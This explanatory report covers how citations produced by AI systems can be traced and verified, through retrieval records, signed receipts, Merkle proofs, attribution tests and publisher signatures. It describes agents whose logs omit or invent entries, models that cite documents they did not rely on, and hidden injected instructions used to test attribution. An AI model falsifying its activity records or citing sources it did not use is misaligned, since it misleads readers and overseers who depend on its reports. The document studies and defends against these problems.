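An automatic checker starts from a finished citation and has to find the source again, which often fails. A system that retrieves documents already had the source when it wrote the answer. If it records what it fetched and what it gave the model, a checker can go straight to the right passage. This record is the citation's retrieval provenance.

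The record is also the obvious way to run the eighth test, which checks whether the system fetched and used the source. A trustworthy record can show that the system fetched a document and that the model received a particular passage. It can't show that the model used the passage, although it can sometimes show that the model didn't.

### What the record should contain

In the walking example, the AI system cites page 214 of Okafor and Lind. A full record of that answer might look like this.

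| Field | Example entry | What a reader can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Query | "walking blood pressure older adults" | What the system searched for |
| Time | 3 March 2026, 14:02 | Whether a correction had already appeared |
| Address | A newspaper's website | Where the text came from |
| Hash of the document | 9f2c41… | Whether the reader has the same version |
| Passage given to the model | Paragraphs 3 and 4 | What the model could have read |
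| Link from sentence to passage | Sentence 2 of the answer, paragraph 3 | Which passage to read for that claim |

With this record, a reader would see at once that the system fetched a newspaper story and never opened the article it cited.

A retrieval record can also show whether the system fetched a page before or after writing the sentence that cites it. Some systems write the answer first and then search for documents that agree with it. Wallat and colleagues point out that citations found this way cannot reflect how the model reached its answer. If the system fetched a page only after the model had written the sentence, the page did not influence the sentence, even if it fully supports the claim.

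The record should include the passage as well as the page, because a model often receives only part of what the system fetches. According to Anthropic's *Web search tool*, newer versions of its search let the model write code to filter the results before they enter its input. A list of fetched pages would cover a lot of text that the model never received.

### What developers provide now

Programmers who build on commercial models already receive parts of this record. The table compares the fields in OpenAI's *Web search*, Anthropic's documentation and Google Cloud's *GroundingMetadata* for answers based on web pages.

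| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search queries | Usually | Yes | Yes |
| Pages | Addresses of all pages consulted, on request | Address, title and last update of each result | Address, title and domain of each source |
| Text from the page | None described | Encrypted, plus short extracts | None for web pages |
| Link from answer to source | Position in the answer, address and title | Address, title and up to 150 characters of the cited text | Position in the answer and a list of sources |

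OpenAI's list of pages consulted is often longer than the list of citations, so it can reveal a source that the answer used but did not cite.

None of the three developers lists a hash of the page among these fields. If a reader opens a cited page and can't find the claim, the model may have misread the page, or the site may have changed it since. Without the retrieved text or a hash, the reader can't tell which. OpenAI also lets customers restrict a search to stored copies of pages, which makes a mismatch with the live page more likely.

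Anthropic returns the text of each search result in encrypted form, so that a customer can send it back later in the same conversation. If anyone has altered the encrypted text, the system rejects the request. A customer who saves it therefore has a tamper-evident copy of what the search returned, but only Anthropic can decrypt it.

### Citations tied to exact passages

Developers can offer more precise citations when the customer supplies the documents. Anthropic's *Citations* describes a feature in which software divides each document into sentences, and the model marks in a fixed format which ones it is citing. The software then converts each mark into a location and copies the words from the document, whereas a model that writes the quotation itself may change them. In Anthropic's example, the document reads "The grass is green. The sky is blue." The answer "green" comes with a citation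 to characters 0 to 20, which contain the first sentence.

The programmer Matt Yeung had earlier described a similar design, called Deterministic Quoting. Simon Willison, who writes about AI tools, thinks it is a great idea but notes that developers who build it themselves need sophisticated prompts and complex code. Guan's design works on the same principle, with the model writing a short code and software looking up the passage.

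When a model cites an uploaded file, OpenAI's interface returns the file's name and identifier and the place in the answer where the citation belongs. It doesn't return the cited passage, so the reader has to find it in the file.

Copying whole sentences would have helped in the walking example. The AI system left out the end of the sentence on page 214, which limited the result to people already taking medication. An attentive reader would have noticed the omission within seconds if the software had displayed the complete sentence under the claim. But the reader might never have seen the limitation if it had been in the next sentence.

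In documentation from earlier in 2026, Anthropic guaranteed that the feature's citations contain valid pointers to the supplied documents. That guarantee rules out invented documents and altered quotations, but not support errors, because the model still chooses which sentence to cite. The model may also cite nothing, and the current documentation tells programmers to check that each value they extract has a citation. In Anthropic's tests, the feature produced citations with better recall and precision than prompt instructions did. We would expect this, but a developer's test of its own product is weak evidence of how large the improvement is.

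Even a valid pointer may not give the page number a reader needs. For PDFs, the feature counts pages from the start of the file, so it might cite page 214 of a journal as page 6 of the article's PDF. It also can't cite scanned pages without extractable text, which rules out many older sources.

### Can the reader believe the log?

In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) objects that AI agents' activity logs come from the same party whose activity they record. A faulty or compromised agent can omit, change or invent entries, and even the company running the agent has no independent way to detect this.

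One remedy is to have the software that runs the agent, rather than the model, record each retrieval. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), this software issues a signed receipt each time the agent uses a tool, such as a search. The receipt contains the tool's name, the time, the number of results, and hashes of the input and output. A checker can then detect an answer that claims a search returned five results when the receipt records three. The checker can also detect a claimed search that never happened, because it has no receipt, and a search that has a receipt but isn't mentioned in the answer.

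These receipts protect readers from the model's mistakes, but not from a dishonest operator, who controls the software that signs them. Figuera proposes that the service receiving the request sign the receipt instead. In the walking example, the newspaper's website would sign a statement that it received a request for the story at 14:02. It would encrypt the receipt so that only the agent's owner could read it, and add it to a transparency log, a public list that nobody can secretly rewrite. This would prevent the operator from inventing or hiding a visit. But millions of websites would have to adopt the system, and they have little reason to. The receipt also couldn't show which paragraphs the operator gave to the model, because the website can't see that step.

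An intact record can still contain a bad citation, so *Actions with Receipts* (2026) reports separately whether the record is intact and whether the evidence supports the claim. Readers would probably take a single "verified" label to mean that the claim is true.

### Committing to a collection of documents

An operator with its own collection, such as a legal database, can prove later that it has not swapped or altered a document. It does this by publishing a single hash in advance, which it calculates with a Merkle tree, a tree of hashes. With eight documents, the steps are:

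1. Compute the hash of each document, h1 to h8.
2. Join the hashes in pairs and hash each pair, which gives h12, h34, h56 and h78.
3. Pair and hash again, which gives h1234 and h5678.
4. Hash those two together to get the root, and publish it.

To prove that document 3 was in the collection, the operator gives the reader the document and the hashes h4, h12 and h5678. The reader computes h3 from the document, combines it with h4 to get h34, combines that with h12 to get h1234, and combines that with h5678 to get the root. If the result matches the published root, the document was in the collection in exactly this form. To cheat, the operator would need a different document that produces the same root, and with a modern hash function nobody knows how to find one.

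Each doubling of the collection adds one hash to the proof. With n documents, a proof needs log₂ n hashes, rounded up, so 8 documents need 3 hashes and 1,048,576 documents need 20. At 32 bytes per hash, a common size, the proof for a million documents is 640 bytes. *TensorCommitments* (2026) gives the general formula for a tree that joins B hashes at a time, which is about (B − 1) × log_B n. Joining 16 at a time would need 15 × 5 = 75 hashes for the same collection, so joining hashes in pairs gives the shortest proofs.

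The operator must publish the root before any dispute arises, or it could build a new tree around an altered document. It must also show everyone the same root, which a transparency log can help ensure. Even then, the proof shows only that the document was in the collection, not that the system retrieved it for a particular answer. The operator may also have put a forged article there from the start, which only something like a publisher's signature could reveal.

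Nobody can commit to the whole web in advance. A web search company could instead build a tree each night from that day's retrieval records and publish the root. This would prevent it from rewriting old records after a complaint, but not from recording something false in the first place.

*TrustRAG* (2026) applies similar checks while a system is answering. It stores evidence about documents and a committee's credibility scores for them on blockchains (shared ledgers). If the hashes of the retrieved documents don't match those on the ledgers, the system stops. Otherwise it returns the answer with a certificate that the user's software can check. The certificate can prove which score the committee gave a document, but not that the score is accurate.

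### Did the search run as promised?

A reader may also want to know why the system chose these passages and not others. *V3DB* (Qiu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) warns that an operator might cut a search short to save money, use an outdated copy of the collection, or hide unfavourable items about a sponsor. The results would look normal in each case.

Many retrieval systems search by meaning. They convert each passage into a long list of numbers, called a vector, so that passages with similar meanings have similar vectors. They convert the question the same way and look for the passages with the closest vectors. Checking every passage would be slow, so they use an index to examine only the most promising ones.

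An operator can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it ran this search correctly. This is a cryptographic method for proving that a calculation was right without revealing the data. In Qiu and colleagues' design, the operator first commits to a version of its collection. If a user challenges a result, the operator produces a proof that the published search method gives exactly that result on that version. With 65,536 vectors and demanding settings, generating the proof took 24 seconds and 447 gigabytes of memory, but checking it took about a hundredth of a second.

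Proofs have since become much faster to generate. In *Atlas* (Avramov, Lycklama and colleagues, 2026), a proof for a collection of a million vectors took 0.8 seconds to generate and 40 milliseconds to check, and was 16.5 kilobytes. Generating a proof for 100 million vectors took 2.0 seconds. Atlas was also more accurate on the same million-vector benchmark, ranking the closest vector first for more than 90 percent of queries with practical settings, compared with about half for V3DB. V3DB's lower accuracy came from its search method, not its proofs, since a version without proofs did no better.

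Neither system proves that the index is complete. If the operator left Okafor and Lind's article out when it built the index, every later search would miss it and every proof would still pass. Qiu and colleagues also leave out the step that converts the question into numbers, and their system doesn't force an operator to produce a proof when challenged.

Attested hardware offers a different kind of evidence. Some processors can run a program in a protected area that the machine's owner cannot read or alter. The chip signs a statement, called an attestation, identifying the program by its hash. A proof like Atlas covers only the search, but an attested program could also fetch the page, select the passage and pass it to the model. Attestation also avoids the heavy calculation that proofs require.

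In return, readers have to trust the chip's maker, the service that confirms the attestation, and the chip's resistance to attacks that extract secrets from signals such as its timing or power use. Someone also has to read the program to check that it works properly, because attestation only shows which program ran. Qiu and colleagues add that the protected hardware must run for every query, even though users will challenge very few.

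| What the reader wants to know | Evidence | What the reader must still trust |
|---|---|---|
| Did the system fetch this page? | The operator's log | The operator |
| Did the system fetch this page? | A receipt signed by the website | The website and the security of its key |
| Was this document in the collection? | A Merkle proof | That everyone saw the same root, and that the stored copy was genuine |
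| Did the search follow the published method? | A zero-knowledge proof | Whoever built the index and converted the question |
| Which program handled the request? | An attestation | The chip maker, the attestation service, and whoever examined the program |

For most readers, the operator's ordinary log would be a big improvement. The stronger forms of evidence are useful mainly when the operator has a motive to cheat, such as payment from an advertiser.

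### Support and reliance

Even a perfect retrieval record shows only what the model was given. It doesn't settle whether a passage supports the claim or, separately, whether the model relied on that passage. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) calls sources that support a statement "corroborative" and sources that caused the model to write it "contributive".

A source can support a claim without the model having relied on it, or be relied on without supporting the claim. The page that confirms Berlin as Germany's capital supports the answer even if the model wrote that answer from memory. In the walking example, if the model had read page 214 and left out the limitation to people taking medication, it would have relied on a passage that doesn't support its claim.

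Reliance matters to readers who trust a citation without opening the source, to developers looking for the cause of an error, and to publishers who want credit or payment when an answer uses their work.

Wallat and colleagues tested whether Command R+, a model that the company Cohere had trained to answer from documents and cite them, relied on the documents it cited. The model first wrote an answer without citations and then a version with them. The researchers took a short phrase that the model had given a citation for, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of another document, and asked the question again. A document that merely ends with those words doesn't show which penguin is the largest, so a model that relied on its sources should not cite it for that.

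When the researchers added the phrase to a random document, the model cited that document in 12 percent of cases. The rate was 57 percent for documents the model had judged relevant but not cited, and 55 percent for documents it had cited for something else. These rates cover only the 63 to 70 percent of new answers that repeated the original statement.

The paper's headline figure, that up to 57 percent of citations are unfaithful, is probably too high, because a relevant document about penguins may already have contained some support for the answer, and citing it could be reasonable. A random document would almost never contain such support, so the 12 percent figure is easier to interpret. The test also assumes that adding the phrase does not change how the model reaches its answer, and Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that they would have to examine the model's internal states to confirm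 this. They tested a compressed version of one 2024 model. Khan and Bhuyan's later test, which also planted words from the answer, found the same behaviour in four other models.

### Removing a passage to see what changes

A more direct test is to take a passage away and see whether the model would still write the same thing. ContextCite does this for every sentence in the model's input. Removing sentences one at a time would take too long for a long document, so the method removes many at once:

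1. Make a set of trial inputs, usually 32 or more, each with a random half or so of the sentences removed.
2. For each trial, calculate the probability p that the model would write the original statement.
3. Find a weight for each sentence so that the weights of the sentences left in a trial predict p as well as possible.

The prediction has the form

log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d,

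where v is 1 if a sentence is present and 0 if it is missing, w is the sentence's weight, and b is a constant. The left side replaces p because a probability can't go below 0 or above 1, while a sum of weights can. If removing one sentence cuts p from 0.9 to 0.1, the left side falls from 2.2 to −2.2, so that sentence has a weight of 4.4. The method sets most weights to zero, since a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 trials were enough to find the two sentences, out of 98, that were mainly responsible.

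Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite by hiding instructions in a document. The instructions made the model give a false response, so the researchers knew which text had caused it. ContextCite ranked the hidden instructions as the most influential text more than 95 percent of the time. This is good evidence that it can find a strong cause. Ordinary citations are harder to trace because several passages and the model's memory may all have contributed to the response.

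If two passages contain the same fact, removing either one changes little, so each gets only about half the weight it would have had alone. If the model can state the fact without the passage, removing the passage may change nothing, even if the model processed it. The method also keeps the earlier part of the answer in place while testing a later sentence, so a conclusion that repeats an earlier paragraph may seem to depend on no source.

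The test also takes at least 32 extra passes through the model per answer, and it requires the model's probabilities, which an outside reader usually can't get. An operator could run the test on a random sample of answers, or only when someone disputes a citation. Cohen-Wang and colleagues published their tests in 2024, so the results don't show how well the method works on today's research agents, which search many times before they answer.

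### Answers from memory

When a model answers without retrieving anything, there is no retrieved passage to record or remove, so the closest substitute is to search its training text. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this for the OLMo models, whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes all of their training data. One model's data contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens (words or parts of words).

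The tool finds stretches of an answer that appear word for word in the training data, keeps the longest and most unusual ones, and shows up to ten documents for each. It processes an average answer in about 4.5 seconds because the developers sorted the data alphabetically from every possible starting point, so finding a phrase is like looking up a word in a dictionary. When a model wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, the tool found the same words in training documents and linked to the original web pages.

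A reader can use those pages to check the claim, but they are not citations. Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn against treating a match as the cause of the answer or as evidence for it. The model may have learned the fact from many other pages that word it differently, and the matching page may be wrong. Many matches are only loosely relevant. When another AI model rated relevance on a scale from 0 to 3, the first document shown scored 1.82 on average.

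Exact matching also fails when the wording changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested the tool on code after renaming the variables. The tool did well on very short snippets, but in those longer than 15 tokens the new names broke up the matches, and the true source no longer ranked first. Paraphrasing a research finding would probably cause the same problem. Most developers don't publish their training data, so outsiders cannot use the tool on the leading commercial models.

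### Privacy, cost and copyright

The strongest reason not to keep retrieval records is privacy. A list of queries and pages can reveal an illness, a legal problem or a company's plans. *Actions with Receipts* warns that such logs can retain sensitive text and details that link entries to a person. It recommends controlling access, collecting less data and limiting how long operators keep it. Some customers already insist on retention limits. Under Anthropic's zero data retention agreements, the company doesn't store what a customer sends through the citations feature after returning the response.

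The user can keep the record instead, but a court or an editor might then suspect the user of editing it. The operator could remove that doubt by signing each record, or by keeping only its hash and including it in the nightly Merkle tree. The user could later prove the record was genuine, and the operator would not need to keep the conversation. But someone who suspects that a person searched for a particular disease could hash the likely queries and see if any match the stored hash. Adding a long random number to each record before hashing it prevents this.

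Storage is a weaker objection. If a service gave a billion answers a day, each using 20 passages of 2,000 characters, keeping every passage would take 40 terabytes a day, about as much disk space as OLMoTrace provides for its index. Keeping only a 32-byte hash of each passage would take 0.64 terabytes a day. A company could also store popular passages once and have each record refer to them. The heavier tests don't have to run on every answer, since V3DB produces a proof only when a user challenges a result.

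Many collections contain licensed or paywalled text, so copyright prevents an operator from publishing them to prove that it searched them properly. Zero-knowledge proofs were designed to prove a claim without revealing the data behind it. A hash of a long document also reveals nothing useful about the text, but a reader with a subscription can open the article, compute its hash and compare it with the record. For web pages, the operator should hash the extracted passage instead of the whole page, because a new advertisement or date would change the page's hash.

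A hash can only confirm a copy that someone still has. If the newspaper deletes its story about the walking trial, the record will still show that the system fetched something at 14:02, but nobody will be able to read it unless the operator, the user or an archive kept the text.

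## Could publishers sign their sources, and what would a signature show?

A reader who follows a citation to a web page may find the page gone or its text changed. If the publisher had signed the original article, anyone with a copy could prove where it came from and that nobody had altered it. Technical standards for this exist, but publishers have mostly applied them to pictures and video.

### How often cited pages change or vanish

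In 2013, Zittrain, Albert and Lessig collected the 555 web links in US Supreme Court opinions, the earliest from 1996, and had assistants open every link that still returned a page (*Perma*, 2014). Half of the 555 no longer led to the material the Court had cited. Of the 353 that still opened a page, more than a fifth led to something else, often the site's home page or an error message. The owner of one site, cited in a 2011 case, had replaced its contents with a comment on the Court's citation and on how quickly online information disappears.

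The same researchers reported that more than 70 percent of the links in three Harvard law journals had failed, which is probably too high. They sampled each type of server response separately, so dead links made up a larger share of the sample than of the journals' footnotes. Between 60 and 67 percent of all the links opened a page, and 64 to 68 percent of those pages still had the cited material. Multiplying the two rates for each journal gives 38 to 45 percent of links still leading to the cited material, so the failure rate was more likely 55 to 62 percent.

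Pew Research Center's *When Online Content Disappears* (2024) reports that 38 percent of a sample of web pages from 2013 were inaccessible by October 2023, compared with 8 percent of those from 2023. More than half of Wikipedia articles had at least one dead link in their references.

The newest study, *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer* (Zhang, 2026), used 6,156 citations from AI answers written in 2023. Experts had judged that each citation supported its claim at least partly. In October 2026, Zhang's software tried to fetch the cited pages again.

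| Result | Share of citations |
|---|---|
| The page was gone | 11.0% |
| The site refused the software, or the connection failed | 36.4% |
| Something opened, but without the page's main content | 12.2% |
| The page opened with its content | 40.5% |

A person with a browser could open many of the pages in the second row, so the table reflects an automatic checker's access better than a reader's. The third row includes error messages, bot checks, and pages that load their text only after the software has stopped checking.

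Where Zhang could compare the old and new text, 5.8 percent of the pages that had supported the claim in 2023 no longer did. If Zhang had assumed that everything that opened was the real page, the figure would have been 21.9 percent. Neither figure is exact, because a language model made the comparisons, but the gap suggests that measuring by software alone can overstate how many sources have changed.

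*Examining persistence of European open repository infrastructure* (2026) cites a much higher figure from a 2016 study of scholarly articles, in which more than 75 percent of references to web pages led to content that had changed since the author cited it. The two results are compatible, because most edits to a page don't change the cited fact. Pages seem to disappear or block checking software far more often than they lose the cited fact. But a changed page can do more harm, because a reader may not notice that anything is missing.

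### What an archived copy proves

The simplest remedy is to save a copy of the page when citing it. Perma.cc, from Harvard's Library Innovation Lab, does this for authors and journal editors. The author submits a web address, and Perma saves the page and returns a permanent link to print beside the original. Zittrain and colleagues wanted libraries around the world to share the copies, because an archive with a single owner can disappear too. Robust Links, a related proposal, adds details of the archived copy to the link so software can offer the reader either the live page or the copy.

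The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine also saves pages without being asked. The Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026) looked up the 5.4 million addresses in Pew's data. About 26 percent were dead, including 16 percent that had copies in the Wayback Machine and 10 percent that did not. Another 18 percent still worked but had no copy, so they could be lost at any time. Coverage was worse for older pages, with copies of only about two fifths of the dead ones from 2013. The results for recent years are inflated because the archive had imported pages from the collection that Pew sampled.

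Studies of AI citations can mistake real addresses for invented ones. Every address in Pew's data once led to a real page, but one in ten would count as invented under the rule that Rao and colleagues used for dead links. The share would probably be lower for the newer pages that AI systems tend to cite.

An archived copy is only as trustworthy as the archive. In January 2026, the operator of archive.today, which has no connection with the Internet Archive, used its visitors' browsers to attack a small blog. In February, Wikipedia editors found that the operator had also altered some archived pages, replacing an alias with the name of the blog's owner. Mitchsavl (2026), in *English Wikipedia deprecates archive.today after DDoS against blog, altered content*, reports that editors decided two days later to remove the English Wikipedia's almost 700,000 links to the site. The main objection to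 removing them was that many sources survived nowhere else.

Nobody in that discussion showed that the operator had changed pages unrelated to the dispute, but a reader can't tell which copies are untouched. If the editors who added the links had recorded a hash of each copy, a reader could detect any later change. Matching copies in two independent archives would also be good evidence that neither had been altered.

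### Why a secure connection leaves no evidence

Most websites already use cryptography, but only the person who was connected at the time can rely on it as proof of what a site published.

When a browser opens a secure page, the website identifies itself with a certificate and signs the opening exchange. The two computers then agree on secret keys, which they use to encrypt the page and detect any change to it in transit. The reader can be confident that the page came from that site. But because both computers hold the same keys, the reader could have written any text and protected it in the same way. A saved recording of the visit therefore can't prove to an editor or a judge what the site sent, and neither can a screenshot.

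A digital signature avoids this problem, because only the publisher holds the secret key.

### Signing the article

The best-known standard for signing media comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose steering committee includes Adobe, the BBC, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its technical specification, C2PA (2026), works roughly like this for an article:

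1. The publisher's software computes a hash of the article.
2. It puts the hash in a list with other statements, such as how the publisher made the article and whether AI was involved.
3. It signs the list and adds a time-stamp from an independent service.
4. It attaches the signed list, which C2PA calls a manifest, to the article or stores it elsewhere.

A reader's software recomputes the hash and compares it with the one in the manifest. It also checks the signature, the timestamp, and whether anyone has revoked the certificate that links the key to its holder.

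That certificate now identifies the signing software, not the publisher. The publisher adds its name with a second signature and its own certificate. The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which sets technical standards for the news industry, keeps a list of publishers whose identity it has verified. IPTC began with the BBC and Canada's CBC and has since added others, including Agence France-Presse.

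C2PA started with images and added support for plain text in December 2025. *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* is free code from Encypher, the company that wrote the text specification. It offers three ways to attach a manifest. A web page can contain the manifest or a link to it in its code, and a program or data file can hold one in a comment. For plain text, the software converts the manifest to invisible characters and adds them to the end. Each of the 256 possible byte values has its own invisible character, so a 5,000-byte manifest adds about 5,000 characters to the text.

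Copying and pasting preserves the invisible characters only if the reader copies the end of the text. Even then, the reader can't check a single paragraph alone, because the hash normally covers the whole article. AI systems usually extract a few passages and discard the rest, but to keep its citations checkable, an AI company would have to keep the whole signed article for each one. Alternatively, publishers could sign the root of a Merkle tree built from an article's paragraphs, which would let a reader check one paragraph alone.

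Web pages are also difficult to sign because the specification doesn't let software leave advertisements out of the hash. The software can leave out only the manifest itself and descriptive data such as captions. A site that shows each visitor different advertisements would have to sign every version it sends, or offer a copy of the article without advertisements for checking.

### Signing what the website sends

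HTTP message signatures, a standard that the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published in 2024, suit changing pages better. HTTP is the protocol browsers and websites use to exchange pages. Under this standard, a website signs selected parts of its response, such as the time and a hash of the page, and sends the signature in the headers, the lines of technical information that come before the page.

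The website should include the requested address in the signed list. Otherwise someone could take a genuine response from one page and present it as the contents of another. The reader's software must also save the headers with the page, which browsers don't normally do when someone saves an article.

So far, these signatures have mainly been used on requests to websites rather than on the pages sent back. Some AI agents sign their requests so that a site can recognise them and decide which to admit, but this gives readers no evidence about the site's pages.

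### Proof without the publisher's help

Some publishers have a reason not to sign their documents, because a signature would make it easy to prove that they changed one later. Zittrain and colleagues mention accusations that the White House had changed old press releases without saying so.

TLSNotary, an open-source project, lets a reader collect evidence from a site without the site having to change anything. The reader's computer opens an ordinary secure connection to the site with the help of a second computer, the notary. Each holds only a share of the secret keys, and they run the connection together without revealing their shares to each other, so the reader can't forge a response from the site. Afterwards the notary signs a statement about the session, and the reader can reveal the article while hiding private details such as a password.

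Anyone who relies on this proof must trust that the reader and the notary didn't conspire, since together they held complete keys. Using several notaries would reduce the risk. The method is also much slower than ordinary browsing because the two computers must do part of the encryption jointly. In some related systems the notary relays the encrypted traffic instead, which is faster but secure only if nobody diverts the connection between the notary and the website.

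Even a genuine proof shows only what the site sent to one visitor. Another visitor may have received a different page, depending on their country, subscription or the time of day.

### A public list of signed versions

A publisher that signs its articles could still sign two versions of the same article, then deny that the first was ever public or not tell readers about the second. A transparency log would make both harder.

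The model is Certificate Transparency, a system for detecting false website certificates. In 2011, intruders at DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued certificates, created a false one for Google's sites, and attackers used it to spy on people in Iran. Google engineers then designed public logs of certificates. The main browsers now reject any certificate that lacks evidence that a log has accepted it, and site owners can watch the logs for certificates they never requested. Someone can still issue a false certificate, but the logs make it hard to use one secretly for long.

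The IETF's SCITT group (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust) has generalised the idea. An issuer signs a statement about an item, such as a piece of software. A log operator checks the statement against its published rules, adds it to the log and returns a receipt. Anyone with the statement and the receipt can later confirm the entry without asking the operator.

Some software already has public records of this kind, through a different project called Sigstore. The download page for Encypher's code lists each file's hash, the repository it came from, and its entry number in Sigstore's log. A newspaper could register each version of an article in the same way, with its address, its hash and the version it replaces. A log of news articles would not need to be unusually large, since one of the Encypher files is entry number 1,704,046,350 in Sigstore's log.

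### Checking an article after a correction

In the earlier example, an AI system cited Okafor and Lind after fetching only a newspaper story about their walking trial. Suppose instead that it had cited the story, and that the newspaper signed and logged its articles.

| Date | What happens | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March, 09:00 | The newspaper reports that walking lowers blood pressure in older adults | Version 1, with a signature, a time-stamp and a log entry |
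| 3 March, 14:02 | The AI system fetches the story and cites it | A retrieval record with the hash 9f2c41…, and a copy of the signed story |
| 5 March, 11:00 | The newspaper adds that all the participants were already taking medication | Version 2, with its own signature and a log entry saying that it replaces version 1 |
| 20 March | A reader follows the link and finds version 2 | |

The reader, or more likely the reader's software, can find out what happened as follows:

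1. Compute the hash of the signed text now on the site. It isn't 9f2c41…, so this is not the version that the AI system recorded.
2. Get the copy of version 1 from the AI company or an archive, and compute its hash. It matches.
3. Check the newspaper's signature and the time-stamp on that copy. The newspaper signed this text, and it existed by 2 March.
4. Search the log for later versions of the same story. Version 2 appears with the date of the correction.

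The AI system represented its source correctly, but the source is no longer valid. The reader should stop relying on the claim, though the system did not invent it.

Without the signature, the AI company could have made up both the story and its hash. If the record had no hash, the reader would know that two versions existed but not which one the system had received. The reader can get from version 1 to version 2 only through the log entry, because the signature on version 1 remains valid after the correction.

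A time-stamp shows that a text existed by a certain moment, but not that it was on the website then. The newspaper might have written version 2 on 1 March and published it later. The order of the log entries is better evidence of what the newspaper had made public at each stage.

If the newspaper forgot to time-stamp version 1, it could add a time-stamp later. C2PA's implementation guidance describes a separate manifest for this, which provides "proof of existence" from that point on. But a time-stamp added on 20 March would not help with a dispute about 3 March.

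### How far publishers have got with text

| Method | Who has to act | Use for articles in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Web archives | The archive, or whoever cites the page | Common |
| C2PA | The publisher | Specification and free code available, but few signs of use |
| HTTP message signatures | The website | Mainly used to identify robots |
| TLSNotary | The reader and a notary | Small projects and trials |
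| Transparency logs | The publisher and a log operator | Common for website certificates and growing for software, not for articles |

In July, IPTC (2026) published a list of publicly available uses of C2PA. The list includes cameras, phones, AI image generators and video, but no publisher that signs the text of its articles. IPTC's *FranceTV sign news broadcasts using C2PA* describes France Télévisions as the first news provider in the world to routinely sign its daily news output, which is video. IPTC signs the images on its blog but doesn't mention signing the posts themselves.

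Readers would also need software that shows the result. According to IPTC, people don't see C2PA information by default, although they can install a browser extension. LinkedIn displays an icon on signed images but removes the signed data from the copy it shows, so users have to trust LinkedIn's check. An AI company could check signatures on its servers and display a similar icon beside a citation. It should also give readers the signed file so they can check the signature themselves.

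### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature is not evidence that an article is true or that it supports a claim. C2PA deliberately does not judge whether the information attached to a file is good or bad, and IPTC's *Media Provenance* makes no claim about the truth of what its verified publishers produce. The AI system that left out the end of a sentence on page 214 would have made the same mistake with a signed copy.

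Readers may mistake a signature for evidence that an article is true. IPTC links to a study of about 6,000 people in the US, Britain and Norway which, according to its title, found that C2PA labels increase trust in news platforms. Publishers will welcome that result, but it is a problem if people also become more willing to believe the claims in labelled articles. A label such as "unchanged since the BBC published it on 2 March" would be less misleading than "verified".

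A thief with a publisher's key can sign forgeries that pass every check until the publisher notices and has the certificate revoked. Trusted time-stamps limit the damage. If someone steals the key on 10 March and the publisher finds out on the 15th, articles time-stamped before the 10th remain reliable, because the thief can't obtain a time-stamp for a past date. Articles signed between those dates are in doubt, and so is anything without a time-stamp. If readers accepted only signatures that appeared in a log, the publisher could watch the log for articles it didn't publish and discover the theft sooner.

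Losing a key is less serious, because the publisher can get a new one. Readers can still check old signatures with the old public key if someone has kept it with its certificate.

The most serious limit is that many useful sources may never be signed by their publishers. AI systems cite government pages, old reports, forum posts and sites that nobody maintains, and signing cannot recover what those pages contained in the past. An archive can, however, sign a statement that it received a particular text from a given address at a given time. Readers would have to trust the archive, but a signed and logged copy would have exposed the changes at archive.today. For existing pages, this seems much more achievable than persuading millions of site owners to sign.

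### Would signatures favour large publishers?

Search engines and AI systems might favor signed sources, because they are easier to check and less likely to be forgeries. Large publishers would probably gain most. IPTC says a publisher's certificate costs hundreds to low thousands of dollars or euros a year, and expects most of the total cost of signing to come from connecting the software to the newsroom's systems. The BBC can easily afford this, but a local newspaper with two staff might not be able to.

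IPTC expects that audiences may increasingly view content without provenance information with suspicion, and hopes that its absence will become a warning sign. This may be reasonable for a video that claims to come from a major broadcaster, but it would be a mistake for text, because the lack of a signature does not indicate whether a text is accurate. An unsigned blog by a specialist may be the best source on a narrow subject. A propaganda site with enough money could sign everything it publishes, although it might not get onto IPTC's list.

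Anonymous writers would reveal their identity if they signed with a certificate in their own name. IPTC suggests that a news organisation could confirm a writer's identity privately and sign the work itself. This would protect only writers whom a news organisation is willing to publish.

Checking a citation doesn't require an expensive proof of identity. The citation already names a web address, so the reader mainly needs to know that whoever controls that address published this text. A site could post its own public key there and sign its pages with free software. Cost was also a problem for website certificates until free ones became widely available in the 2010s, after which even tiny sites could offer secure connections. Like an ordinary link, a key of this kind wouldn't show that the site belongs to a real newspaper.

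Free keys would remove most of the cost but not the risk of unfair ranking. An AI company could use signatures only to establish which version of a page it cited, not to choose its sources. None of these standards requires this, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the company did it.

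## Who does the checking, and what makes them do it?

Page numbers, logs and signatures make a citation easier to check, but they remove no errors unless somebody does the checking. Suppose that a share p of N citations is wrong. Someone checks a share c of the citations, finds a share r of the errors among them (the recall), and corrects every error found. The number of errors that survive is

N × p × (1 − c × r).

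At the 17 percent error rate of medical journals, a set of 1,000 citations starts with 170 errors. The table shows how many remain after checking.

| | Recall of 60% | Recall of 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of citations checked | 169 | 168 |
| 90% of citations checked | 78 | 25 |

Replacing a mediocre checking tool with an excellent one removes less than one extra error if people check one citation in a hundred, but more than 50 if they check 90 in a hundred.

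The formula assumes that people pick citations to check at random. An editor who starts with the suspicious ones will do better, because the result depends on the share of wrong citations that someone checks.

A published paper also has many readers, while a chatbot's answer usually has only one. If 100 readers each check a random 1 percent of a paper's citations, the chance that at least one of them checks a particular citation is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 percent. But a reader who finds an error helps the others only by reporting it, and even authors whose own work has been misrepresented seldom report it.

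### Do readers open the sources?

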